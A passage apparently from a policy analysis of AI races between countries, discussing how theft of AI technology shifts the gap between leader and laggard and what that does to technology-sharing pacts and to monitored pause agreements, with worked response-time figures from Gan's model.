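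A theft's effect on negotiation is less clear. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies pacts in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. A theft could therefore move the gap into or out of the range where a bargain is possible.

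Gan's model of an agreed pause gives less favorable results for rivals that are close together. With the costs and benefits Gan assumes, monitoring is worth paying for only if a country would have at least 6.9 months to respond to a secret advance by the other. In the worked example, a victim with ten times the thief's computing power has 13.4 months to respond before the theft and 5.1 after it, which is too short for a pause. If monitoring cost half as much, about 3.4 months would be enough, and the two sides could keep to a pause for nearly eight months before growing computing power made the response time too short.

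A victim unaware of the theft could still sign such an agreement. It would plan its inspections as if it had 13.4 months to respond, and might not notice a secret advance until the thief had overtaken it.
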